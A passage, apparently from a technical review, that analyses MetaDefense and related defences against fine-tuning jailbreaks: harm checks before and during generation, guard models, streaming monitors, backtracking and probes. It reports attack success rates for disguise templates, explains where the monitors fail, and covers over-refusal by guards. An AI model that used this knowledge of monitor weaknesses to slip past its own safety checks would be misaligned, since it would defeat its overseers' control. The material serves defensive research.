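The inner sum runs over every token of the target, and the verdict is only one word in a text that may be hundreds of tokens long, though the model is trained on the same choice in all 10,000 examples. Taken literally, the formula also trains the model to write the question itself after a request. Training on the customer's own examples, which contain no such question, would presumably remove that habit.

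### Harmful answers in the training targets

The targets for harmful requests still include the original answers. In 2,500 of the examples, the model learns to write the question, the word "harmful" and then the harmful answer. If h is such an answer, training raises

P(h | x, q, "harmful")

The verdict doesn't teach the model to refuse, because a refusal follows it in only half of the harmful examples. In the other half, the requested help follows. The examples for the mid-generation check also contain harmful answers, which begin directly after the request, where the model starts writing if it is asked nothing else.

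The refusal therefore comes mainly from the provider's software, which ends the process before the model writes an answer. If a fault made the server skip the check, or if someone stole the weights, a model with ordinary safety training would still decline some requests, but MetaDefense's model might not. Jiang and Pan test the model with the pre-generation check, the mid-generation check and both, but never with both switched off, so they don't show how often it refuses by itself.

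Relying on the software is reasonable for a hosted model, but the pre-generation check doesn't obviously need harmful answers in its training data. A provider could end each training target at the verdict, or always follow a "harmful" verdict with a refusal. Either would probably teach the verdict just as well, and the second should also produce a model that tends to refuse. The mid-generation check does need harmful text, because the model has to see it to learn to label it.

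### What makes the check work

Both the training and the question are necessary. The following attack success rates, in per cent, are for LLaMA-2-7B after a customer has fine-tuned it on AGNews with 10% harmful examples:

| Setting | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training, no checks | 78.1 | 84.0 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| Checks without the training | 56.9 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 62.5 |
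| Ordinary safety training, no checks | 40.7 | 79.7 | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| Checks with the training | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 3.1 |

Asking an untrained model the questions lowers the rates by 10 to 21 percentage points, so it can sometimes answer them correctly even without training, but the reduction is far too small for a defence. Training the model to give verdicts and then asking for them brings all four rates below 7%.

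The wording of the question matters less. Jiang and Pan tested this on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat by removing its last words, "It is 100%", which they call an answer anchor. Attack success rose from 2.8% to 4.3% under refusal suppression, from 0.1% to 1.2% under prefix injection, and by half a percentage point or less on the other two kinds of request. Differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, one plausible reason is that the anchor makes the model likely to continue with one of the two verdicts. Without it, the model might begin a new sentence, and the server would be comparing two small probabilities.

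Swapping "harmful" and "harmless" in the question left the attack success rates and task accuracies identical to the first decimal place for all four kinds of request. Jiang and Pan may have changed only the question put to one trained model, since models trained separately for each wording would be unlikely to agree so closely.

### Misses and false refusals

The pre-generation check can miss a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. On LLaMA-2-7B, it missed these percentages of harmful requests:

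| Request | SST2 | AGNews | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Prefix injection | 1.3 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| Role play | 7.9 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Refusal suppression | 5.1 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Role play is the hardest template for the check. Prefix injection, which defeated all five of the earlier defences, is much easier for it on two of the three tasks. On this model, the words of agreement that prefix injection adds come after the request. If the server inserts its question before those words, the template can affect the verdict only through the customer's fine-tuning.

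Averaged over the three tasks, the miss rates are 1.4%, 3.2%, 7.5% and 4.6%. Jiang and Pan report the same figures as the attack success rates for the pre-generation check alone. They seem to have counted every missed request as a successful attack, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer. Even the model without added safety training gave harmful output for only about 80% of harmful requests, so it is unlikely that every missed request led to a harmful answer. If they did count misses this way, the check alone is slightly safer than these figures suggest.

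False refusals were rare. The check refused 1.38% of the film reviews in the role-play experiment and 0.23% in the other three, and it refused no news stories or maths problems. Jiang and Pan call its precision near-perfect. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct, so it depends on how common harmful requests are. If they are rare in a real service, most refusals could be wrong even with a low false refusal rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the check makes errors at the rates for film reviews and role play. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly refuse 92 and wrongly refuse about 1,380, or about 15 harmless requests for every harmful one.

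### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

The false refusal rate could also be much higher than 1.38% on other requests, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous. Jiang and Pan measured it only on the tasks the customer had just trained the model to do.

Other papers have run this test on guard models, mostly with the XSTest and OR-Bench collections. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested Llama Guard on OR-Bench and on the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested Arbiter, a guard that writes out its reasoning before deciding. *PGuard* (2026) compared several versions of its guard with other guards, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter guard as one part of a larger defence.

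| Guard | Harmless requests | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AlpacaEval | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard | OR-Bench | 2.2 |
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.8 |
| PGuard, best version | XSTest and OR-Bench, averaged | 6.1 |
| PGuard, other versions | XSTest and OR-Bench, averaged | 13.6–15.4 |
| NExT-Guard | XSTest and OR-Bench, averaged | 17.4 |
| SIREN | XSTest and OR-Bench, averaged | 22.4 |
| 8-billion-parameter guard | OR-Bench | 35 |

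*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a guard that skips the written reasoning has a lower rate than Arbiter.

The two rates for OR-Bench alone differ by a factor of 16. Part of the gap arises because the 35% also counts requests that the guard let through but the model behind it refused. On a separate set of 100 harmless requests, that model refused 8% with no guard, and adding the guard raised the total to 26%. The papers may also have used different versions of the guard, different thresholds or different samples of OR-Bench, so neither figure is a safe estimate for another system.

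A low refusal rate may mean that a detector flags very little. In *HE-Guardrail*, two other detectors refused at most 0.2% of OR-Bench prompts, but they also stopped fewer attacks than Llama Guard.

False refusals tend to be less frequent on everyday requests. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found that Llama Guard handled 98% of ordinary harmless prompts correctly, and the versions of *PGuard* blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text requests from real traffic. These averages may not apply to a fine-tuning customer, whose requests mostly concern one task. A hospital or a security firm, for example, could send mainly the kinds of requests that guards wrongly refuse.

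Scale AI's *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports that safety-tuned models refused legitimate computer security requests whose language resembled that of an attack. The study used 2,390 real examples from a college cyber-defence competition. The models themselves refused, without a separate classifier. A check trained to judge requests could easily make the same mistake.

MetaDefense may be especially prone to such errors because all its harmless training examples come from Alpaca, and none were chosen because they contain alarming words. But the check uses what the language model has learned about the meaning of requests, which might prevent some of these errors. MetaDefense needs to be tested directly on XSTest or OR-Bench.

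### Fewer false refusals, more misses

A provider can lower the false refusal rate by raising the threshold, but the check will then miss more harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much four guard models miss when each flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The harmful test set had 647 requests, each with an indirect, a direct and a blunt wording that shared the same aim.

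Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did best on the indirect versions, flagging 59%. Gemma-4-31B, the model behind the guards, answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect, so the guards were weakest on the wording that the model answered most often. Allowing ten times as many false alarms helped, but the guards still missed, on average, more than a third of the requests that the model refused when blunt and answered when worded more softly.

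After a fine-tuning jailbreak, the model would probably answer bluntly worded harmful requests too, so catching them is more useful in a fine-tuning service than in Karne's experiment. But a customer can still ask indirectly, and Jiang and Pan did not test MetaDefense on softened wording.

Training can help a guard catch indirectly worded harmful requests. Karne trained Qwen3Guard, one of the four guards, on harmful and harmless requests written at all three levels of bluntness. The guard then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the model answers, up from 24%, and improved on benchmarks it had not seen. Karne also tried to reduce false refusals by adding harmless questions from an over-refusal collection to the training data. This eliminated the gains on the unseen benchmarks because the guard learned to discount indirect phrasing. A provider that added such questions to MetaDefense's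 alignment data would need to check for the same side effect.

### How guard models reach a verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) used much the same idea as MetaDefense's check two years earlier. In *Llama Guard*, they trained LLaMA-2-7B, the model in many of Jiang and Pan's experiments, to give a one-word verdict on a request or an answer. The main differences are that Llama Guard is separate from the model that answers the request and that its input states what counts as unsafe.

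The guard's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard's first token is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories the text violates. The probability of the first token also serves as a score, so a provider can choose its own threshold.

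Meta's in-house experts labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for the project, three quarters of which were used for training. In some training examples, the researchers removed every violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". This trains the guard to classify content using the list it is given, so a provider can change its policy by editing the list. MetaDefense's question contains no such list, so the alignment data determines what "harmful" means. Changing that meaning would require new training, followed by a new fine-tuning job for every customer.

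Later guards keep the basic design. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a 12-billion-parameter model cut down from the larger Llama 4 Scout. It runs on a single GPU, handles images as well as text and covers 14 categories of hazard. In Meta's own test on English text, which did not cover requests, it caught 69% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Meta reports that in some internal tests, filtering requests prevented more violations than filtering outputs but also raised the refusal rate more. Blocking an unsafe request before generation removes the model's chance to answer it safely, while filtering only the output keeps that chance.

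The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe" for text that some policies would allow and others forbid. The team trained one model biased towards "unsafe" and another biased towards "safe", then gave the new label to examples on which the two models disagreed. A provider can run the guard in a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which allows it. The guard can also flag an attempt to override the model's instructions as a separate violation, so it may detect a disguise as well as the request inside it.

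Qwen3Guard's training set has over 1.19 million examples, more than a hundred times as many as MetaDefense's pre-generation set. Qwen3Guard's set includes pairs of requests with similar phrasing but different labels, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake. These pairs should discourage the guard from relying on sentence form, a weakness Wang and colleagues found in their probes.

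The report measures accuracy with F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Over seven English sets of requests, the largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0, Llama Guard 3 79.4 and Llama Guard 4 75.9. The 90.0 is inflated because the team chose the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes for each set. With either mode fixed in advance, the average is about 86, still above both versions of Llama Guard but slightly below PolyGuard, a rival guard, at 87.0. The better mode varies between sets, so much of what looks like error in a guard model may be disagreement about policy. On ToxicChat the loose mode scores 82.8 and the strict mode 68.9, while on Aegis the strict mode scores 91.4 and the loose mode 76.0.

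### What a separate model costs

Jiang and Pan argue that a separate guard requires a lot of extra memory and computation. Their 7-billion-parameter model needs 26.3 GB of memory, and adding Llama Guard doubles this to 52.6 GB. The guard also has to process each request from the beginning, because it can't use the other model's KV cache.

The doubling in memory comes from pairing a model with a guard of the same size. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as LLaMA-2-7B, and still averages about 85 on the English requests with its mode fixed. One guard can also check requests for many customers' models, so they share the memory it uses. The memory argument for MetaDefense is therefore weaker for a large service than a test with one model and one guard suggests.

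Another advantage of a separate guard, and a more important one in a fine-tuning service, is that the customer's training never changes the guard's weights. MetaDefense gets its verdict from the model that the customer has just trained, and a customer may try to train that model to give the wrong verdict. The provider can also improve the guard for all customers at once, without retraining any of their models.

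Letting the model judge the requests it receives makes the most sense when the alternative is a much smaller guard model. A small guard may not understand a request in code or cipher that a large model can read and answer. A model that does its own checking doesn't have this gap, although it may still fail to use what it understands in its verdict.

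## Checking the answer while it is being written

A mid-generation check judges the partial answer while the model is still writing it. Jiang and Pan added one because the pre-generation check misses some harmful requests. The model starts to answer these requests, and the partial answer gives the server more evidence than the request alone.

A provider could instead wait for the complete answer and then classify it. Jiang and Pan tested this by using a second model to filter answers from LLaMA-2-7B, which had been fine-tuned on AGNews with 10% harmful examples. Depending on the template, the filter allowed 0.3% to 5.6% of attacks, and MetaDefense with both its checks allowed 0.2% to 6.4%. The two were about equally safe, but MetaDefense was faster. It took 0.56 seconds per test request, compared with 4.33 seconds for the filter, probably because its pre-generation check refuses most harmful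 requests before the model writes anything. With a filter on finished answers, the provider also has to either hold back the answer until it is complete or show it as it is written and risk having to withdraw it.

### The question and the pauses

MetaDefense pauses the answer at intervals and appends the question "Is this response harmful or harmless? It is 100%". As in the request check, the server compares the probabilities of the two possible next words. It stops the answer if

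P("harmful" | x, y₁, …, y_n, q′) > P("harmless" | x, y₁, …, y_n, q′)

where x is the request, y₁ to y_n are the tokens written so far, and q′ is the question. Otherwise the server drops the question and the model continues from the cached text.

The same probability determines how many tokens the model writes before the next pause:

k = γ × P("harmless")

The provider chooses γ, which is the longest possible stretch. For the first stretch, the probability comes from the pre-generation check.

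The model continues only if "harmless" is the likelier word. If the two words hold nearly all the probability, P("harmless") is above one half, so k, the number of tokens before the next check, lies between γ/2 and γ. At γ = 32, the model writes 16 to 32 tokens between checks, or about 10 to 20 checks in a 320-token answer. The rule is less adaptive than it looks, since an answer the model is certain is harmless gets at most twice as long a stretch as one that barely passes.

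Stretches can be much shorter if most of the probability goes to other words. With 0.04 for "harmless" and 0.03 for "harmful", k is 1.28. The published procedure does not specify rounding. If k were rounded down to zero, the server would repeat the same check forever, so a provider would need to set a minimum.

The checks add little computation. Writing 320 tokens takes 320 passes through the model, and each check adds one pass over a short question, so 10 to 20 checks increase the number of passes by 3% to 6%. On GSM8K problems, Jiang and Pan measured 3.67 seconds per answer with MetaDefense and 3.62 seconds with ordinary safety training.

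A smaller γ lowered the attack success rate for every template and ended harmful answers sooner, but it slowed the maths answers. Jiang and Pan recommend a γ between 16 and 64. By the derivation above, stretches are 8 to 16 tokens long when γ is 16 and 32 to 64 tokens long when γ is 64. In their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, they checked every 16 tokens instead of using the rule.

The procedure returns the answer as soon as the model finishes, without checking the last stretch, so an answer shorter than the first stretch gets no check during generation. Thirty tokens are enough to name a chemical or give a quantity. A final check before returning the answer would cover the last stretch, but would require one more pass.

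### What the user has already seen

When the check finds an answer harmful, the procedure returns the partial answer with a refusal to continue. A user who watches the answer appear has already read that part. At γ = 32, an answer stopped at the first check is 16 to 32 tokens long, which may be no more than an introductory sentence, while one stopped at the sixth check is roughly 100 to 190 tokens long.

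To prevent this, the server could buffer each stretch of text until the check judges it harmless. But the text would arrive in bursts and the first words would come later. At 50 tokens a second, for example, 32 tokens take about 0.6 seconds. The provider would also have to change the procedure to discard the flagged stretch, because otherwise the user would still receive it with the closing message.

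Buffering doesn't help when an earlier check wrongly passes harmful text, because the user already has that text by the time a later check catches the answer.

### Labels for unfinished answers

To train the check, Jiang and Pan insert the question and a verdict at a random point in each answer in the alignment data. The verdict is "harmful" for harmful answers and "harmless" for refusals and the ordinary answers from Alpaca.

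Every opening fragment of a harmful answer therefore counts as harmful, even if it is only a definition or a warning. Harmless openings like these are probably common. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 requests and answers. Only 46% of the sentences in its harmful answers to harmful requests were harmful. If the harmful sentences were spread at random, more than half of these answers would open with a harmless one. The sentences average about 20 words, roughly the amount of text that MetaDefense's first check covers.

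The model has to rely partly on the request to label an answer's innocent opening "harmful". It can't rely on the request alone, because half of the harmful requests in the training data come with refusals, which count as harmless. The simplest rule that fits the data is that an answer is harmful if the request is harmful and the model hasn't refused. A model that learned this rule might stop a safe and useful answer to a worrying request, since refusals are the only harmless answers to harmful requests in its training data. A disguise that hides the harm in a request could also weaken both checks.

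These labels make more sense as forecasts. Training on them pushes the monitor's estimated probability of harm towards the share of similar requests and openings that led to harmful answers. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) makes forecasting the explicit aim of its monitor, StreamGuard. A guard model scores sampled continuations of an answer, so an innocent opening can get a high score if harm usually follows. Forecasting lets a server stop an answer before any harmful text appears, but the server will also stop some answers that would have stayed harmless.

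The random cuts also produce relatively few training examples for the first check. In a 200-token answer, only 16% of the possible cuts fall within the first 32 tokens, although stopping there would protect the user most. Cutting more of the training answers early might help.

### False alarms over many checks

Each additional check is another chance for the server to stop a harmless answer by mistake. If each check had a 1% false alarm rate and the errors were independent, the server would wrongly stop about 10% of harmless answers with 10 checks and 18% with 20. The real increase would be smaller, because successive checks cover mostly the same text and tend to give the same result.

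Evaluations of streaming monitors usually account for this accumulation. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, an answer counts as flagged if the monitor triggers at any point. Jiang and Pan report false refusals only for the pre-generation check, so the evidence on false refusals from the mid-generation check is indirect. LLaMA-2-7B scored 13.0% to 14.8% on GSM8K with MetaDefense and 13.1% to 15.1% with ordinary safety training, so the check can't be stopping many correct maths answers. Answers to the film-review and news tasks are probably too short to reach a check. None of the three tasks involves long, harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

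### Correcting or restarting an answer

CaC, which Wang, Wu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, has the model finish its answer, criticise it and write another. According to Jiang and Pan, CaC requires added instructions but no training. But the user has to wait for all three steps, and the criticism comes from a model that the customer may have trained to comply with harmful requests.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, train the model to write a special reset token when its answer has become unsafe, and then to write a new answer. The unsafe text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer, which can help it avoid the same mistake. The service deletes everything up to the reset token before returning the result.

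The training examples pair a harmful request x with a safe answer s and an unsafe answer u. Zhang and colleagues cut u at random points until a guard model judges the fragment unsafe. With u′ for this fragment, the loss is

L(θ) = −log P(reset, s | x, u′) − log P(s | x)

averaged over the examples. The first term teaches the model to reset after unsafe text, and the second teaches it to give the safe answer straight away. Neither makes the unsafe fragment itself more likely. MetaDefense's training does make harmful text more likely, and it labels fragments harmful without checking whether they already are.

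After this training alone, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful test requests. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on pairs of better and worse outputs, which rewarded resets after unsafe text and penalised resets after safe text. The reset rate rose to 49.9%. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful requests, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same way without resets. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.8% to 6.1%.

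When an attacker writes the opening of the answer, backtracking reduces the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 85.0% to 2.6%. It is less effective against AutoDAN, which automatically varies handwritten jailbreak prompts and still succeeded 37.0% of the time. Even an attack the researchers designed specifically to suppress the reset token succeeded less often, at 21.0%. The researchers suggest that AutoDAN's long prompts are unlike anything in the model's training. If so, backtracking may also be less effective against other templates the model has not seen.

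Resets also complicate streaming, because a reset can come at any point in the answer. A service would have to withdraw text the user has already read or hold back the whole answer until it is finished. On the harmful test requests, the first useful word came about a second later on average, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Resets almost never occurred on ordinary requests. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a version that regenerates less text, in which the model names the type of violation and goes back a stated number of tokens instead of restarting.

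### The comparison on Qwen

Jiang and Pan compared MetaDefense with CaC and Backtracking on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on AGNews with 10% harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The first two rows come from their main experiments on the same model and task.

| Defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
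| No added safety training | 53.8 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 69.4 | – |
| Ordinary safety training | 20.7 | 41.4 | 31.8 | 61.6 | – |
| CaC | 29.0 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 64.7 | 3.39 |
| Backtracking | 13.7 | 42.9 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 3.13 |
| MetaDefense, both checks | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 13.3 | 0.37 |

Backtracking does better than ordinary safety training on direct requests but no better on prefix injection or refusal suppression, and its rate on role play is twice as high. One likely reason is that the customer's harmful examples contain no reset token, so training on them makes a reset less likely. They also contain no question about harmfulness, so they don't directly train MetaDefense's model to give a different verdict. Zhang and colleagues did not design Backtracking for this attack, and their work excludes the malicious fine-tuning of downloadable models.

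CaC barely helps against role play or refusal suppression, but it reduces the rate for direct requests from 53.8% to 29.0%. This comparison assumes that Jiang and Pan applied CaC to the model without added safety training, as its results on role play suggest.

MetaDefense ran both checks in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how much the mid-generation check contributed. On LLaMA-2-7B, a different model, the mid-generation check alone allowed 10.4% to 32.8% of attacks. This result suggests that the pre-generation check accounts for much of the difference in the table. The short time per request also depends on refusing before the model writes an answer, so it wouldn't apply to harmless requests.

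### Monitors that read every token

A provider can also run a separate monitor that checks the answer as the model writes it. Ordinary guard models are poorly suited to this because they are trained on finished answers. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier on complete answers and tested it on partial ones. Its F1, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, fell from 98.2 to 87.8. It still caught 98.7% of harmful answers, but about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

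Their Streaming Content Monitor learns from individual tokens as well as whole answers. A language model first labelled each sentence in the training data, and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. During training, one part of the monitor scores each token using only the request and the text so far, and another part scores the complete answer. An extra loss links the two:

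L_logic = −log(1 − a + a·m)

Here a is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest score of any token. If a = 1 and m = 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if a = 0, the loss is zero. The loss therefore trains the monitor to give at least one token a high score when it predicts that the whole answer is harmful.

In use, the monitor keeps only the token scores and stops the answer once a set number of tokens look harmful. Raising this number from 1 to 10 increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. A low number might suit a service for children, and a higher one might suit a customer-service assistant.

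The 1.5-billion-parameter monitor reached an F1 of 97.9, nearly matching the classifier that saw complete answers. Li and colleagues report that it stopped answers 18% of the way through on average. A harmful answer in their data runs to about 416 words, so the stop would come after around 75 words, well after MetaDefense's first check. The monitor can judge one token while the model writes the next, so it adds almost no delay. A customer's fine-tuning doesn't change the monitor's weights. But the test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, so the monitor may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

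Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial as the model produces it. *Predict, Don't React* classes this version as a boundary detector, which looks for the point where an answer becomes unsafe, whereas StreamGuard forecasts what will follow. A boundary detector should raise fewer alarms over innocent openings than a forecaster, but it can't act until the model has written some unsafe text. The system in *NExT-Guard* uses neither token labels nor training.

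### Bringing back the model's own refusal

*Any-Depth Alignment* checks an unfinished answer by inserting the tokens that normally introduce the model's turn, which makes harmful content easier to detect. At regular intervals, the server makes a temporary branch of the conversation and adds these tokens to it. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens on the branch, and the server ends the real answer if they contain a refusal. In the other, a linear probe reads the hidden states at the inserted tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything extra.

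The researchers tested both versions on harmful answers that were already well under way. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, then gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of each of that model's answers. The unprotected Gemma model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time. The version that looks for a refusal raised this to between 79.2% and 93.6%, depending on the collection of requests, and the probe raised it to at least 99.7%. Llama Guard 4 flagged 91.0% to 94.9% of the same answers.

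The probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of the answers to XSTest's harmless but alarming questions, compared with 6.2% for the version that looks for a refusal. Each check with the probe took about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer was. With checks every 25 tokens, the probe reduced the success rate of four kinds of jailbreak prompt on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%.

The probe also worked after fine-tuning. After 1,000 training steps on harmless Alpaca data, it still stopped more than 99% of 100-token harmful answers. After training on harmful answers, it stopped about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. The training used LoRA with the same rank and learning rate as Jiang and Pan's attack, so this is some of the best evidence that a model's internal signs of harm can survive a fine-tuning jailbreak. However, the customer in this test did not repeatedly train the model on a disguise template.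 The test also began with 100 tokens of plainly harmful text, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work at MetaDefense's first check, after 16 to 32 tokens, when harm is harder to detect.

### Classifiers on live output

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic describes a system for its models in which one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Both classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden content, so Anthropic can update them for new threats by changing the list and generating new examples.

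The output classifier checks only the answer, so an attacker can evade it by having the answer disguised too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the model replaces sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the answer looks harmful only to someone who has read the request. The paper replaces the two classifiers with one that checks the request first and then checks the answer in batches, together with the request. Paid testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. MetaDefense's mid-generation check also uses the request and the answer together, because the same model has both in its cache.

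The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old system. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues screen every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and pass only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe on the hidden states that the model already computes while writing.

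The probe's training deals with innocent openings differently from MetaDefense's. Each exchange has a single label, but the loss gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for that label, so the probe can call an opening harmless even if the answer later becomes harmful. The probe also averages its raw scores z over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

A single misleading token is then less likely to trigger an alarm, though a real one may come a few tokens later.

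The final system uses one fortieth as much compute as the classifier that reads every exchange in full. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

These are much stronger tests than Jiang and Pan's, because people kept adapting their attacks to the defence instead of using three fixed templates. But the classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which makes a low flag rate easier to achieve. The attackers also couldn't fine-tune the model. In a fine-tuning service, the customer's training could shift the hidden states that the probe uses. If the first stage then missed a harmful exchange, the exchange would never reach the stronger classifier.

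## How well the two checks work together

With both checks running, MetaDefense let through 0.1% to 11.1% of harmful requests on the three models that Jiang and Pan tested most fully. Ordinary safety training on the same models let through 19.5% to 78.2%. The table shows attack success rates against MetaDefense, in per cent, after a customer has fine-tuned each model on data with 10% harmful examples, averaged over the three legitimate tasks.

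| Model | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Role play is the hardest disguise to block on LLaMA-2-7B, refusal suppression on Qwen and prefix injection on LLaMA-3.2. A provider therefore can't assume that the hardest disguise on one model will be the hardest on another. The averages also don't show the worst cases, such as prefix injection on LLaMA-3.2, which succeeded 14.4% of the time when the rest of the upload was film reviews.

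Two smaller experiments gave similar results. On Qwen fine-tuned for high-school chemistry questions, the attacks succeeded 0.1%, 3.6%, 0.2% and 8.7% of the time, in the order of the table, so refusal suppression was again the hardest to stop. On the safety-trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on news stories, no attack succeeded more than 2.8% of the time. Role play succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 6.4% on the base model fine-tuned for the same task.

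Jiang and Pan tested GPT-3.5 Turbo using prefix injection and news sorting. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data raised the attack success rate from 15.0% to 54.0%. When they trained the model with MetaDefense before the same attack, the rate was 1.5%. Accuracy on news sorting was 91.0% with or without the defence.

This is useful evidence that the method works on a model whose weights the researchers couldn't access. But the test covers only one disguise and one task, and it doesn't compare the method with ordinary safety training. Only the defended model was trained on thousands of extra safety examples before the attack, so some of the improvement could come from those examples instead of the checks.

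### What the second check adds

Most of the protection comes from the pre-generation check. Jiang and Pan ran each check on its own on LLaMA-2-7B, which allows a comparison with what two independent checks would achieve together. These are attack success rates in per cent:

| Setting | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-generation check alone | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
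| Mid-generation check alone | 25.1 | 10.4 | 32.8 | 26.6 |
| Both, if their errors were independent | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Both, as measured | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.1 |

The third row is a rough calculation. The probability that both checks miss a request is

P(both miss) = P(pre misses) × P(mid misses | pre misses)

If the errors were independent, the last factor would be the mid-generation check's overall miss rate. For role play, this gives 0.075 × 0.328, or about 2.5%. This treats success rates as miss rates, which isn't exactly right, because an attack can also fail when the model refuses or answers harmlessly without any check stopping it.

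The measured rates are about three to five times the predicted ones. Among requests that had already got past the pre-generation check, the mid-generation check missed 71% of direct requests, 53% of those using prefix injection, 96% of those using role play and 89% of those using refusal suppression (the fourth row divided by the first). Of all the role-play requests, 7.5% got past the pre-generation check and 7.2% got past both.

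The mid-generation check helps most against prefix injection, where it roughly halves the number of successful attacks. The gain is clearest when the customer's task is maths, where the pre-generation check missed 7.4% of the disguised requests and 4.5% got past both checks. With role play and film reviews, adding the mid-generation check left the rate unchanged at 7.9%.

### Why both checks miss the same requests

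The two verdicts come from the same model, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the other. When the model judges a partial answer, its cache still holds the request's keys and values, which it used when it judged the request harmless. A disguise that makes the first verdict wrong can therefore influence the second. The customer's fine-tuning also changes the weights that produce both verdicts.

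The labels in the training data strengthen this link by making the model rely partly on the request when it judges an unfinished answer. If the model misreads the request, it lacks much of the information it needs to judge the opening of the answer.

Some of the overlap would probably remain with separate models, because certain requests are hard for anyone to classify. Jiang and Pan's results from combining Booster with Llama Guard are weak evidence of this. On LLaMA-2-7B, adding Llama Guard stopped between 46% and 65% of the disguised requests that had succeeded against Booster alone, but only about a quarter of the direct ones, whose success rate fell from 3.5% to 2.6%. The few direct requests that Booster's model still answered may have been mild or ambiguous, so Llama Guard could easily have let them through too.

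A more promising design might use the fine-tuned model for the pre-generation check and a separately trained monitor to check the answer. Jiang and Pan tested a separate classifier on finished answers but did not combine it with their pre-generation check.

### Misses and harmful answers

Jiang and Pan's method of counting successful attacks may exaggerate the overlap. In their figures for the pre-generation check alone, they seem to count every missed request as a successful attack, whatever the model then wrote, and they may do the same in their figures for both checks.

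The best example is role play with film reviews, where adding the second check left the rate unchanged at 7.9%. If the moderation model judged the outputs, every request that the first check missed must have led to a harmful answer that the second check also missed, which seems unlikely.

LLM-Classifier, the separate request classifier, shows a similar pattern. With it, the attack success rate for role play on LLaMA-3.2 was 8.1% on all three tasks. Without it, the fine-tuned models gave harmful output for 66.1% to 78.3% of these requests, depending on the task. If the rates with the classifier counted harmful outputs, they should also have differed between tasks.

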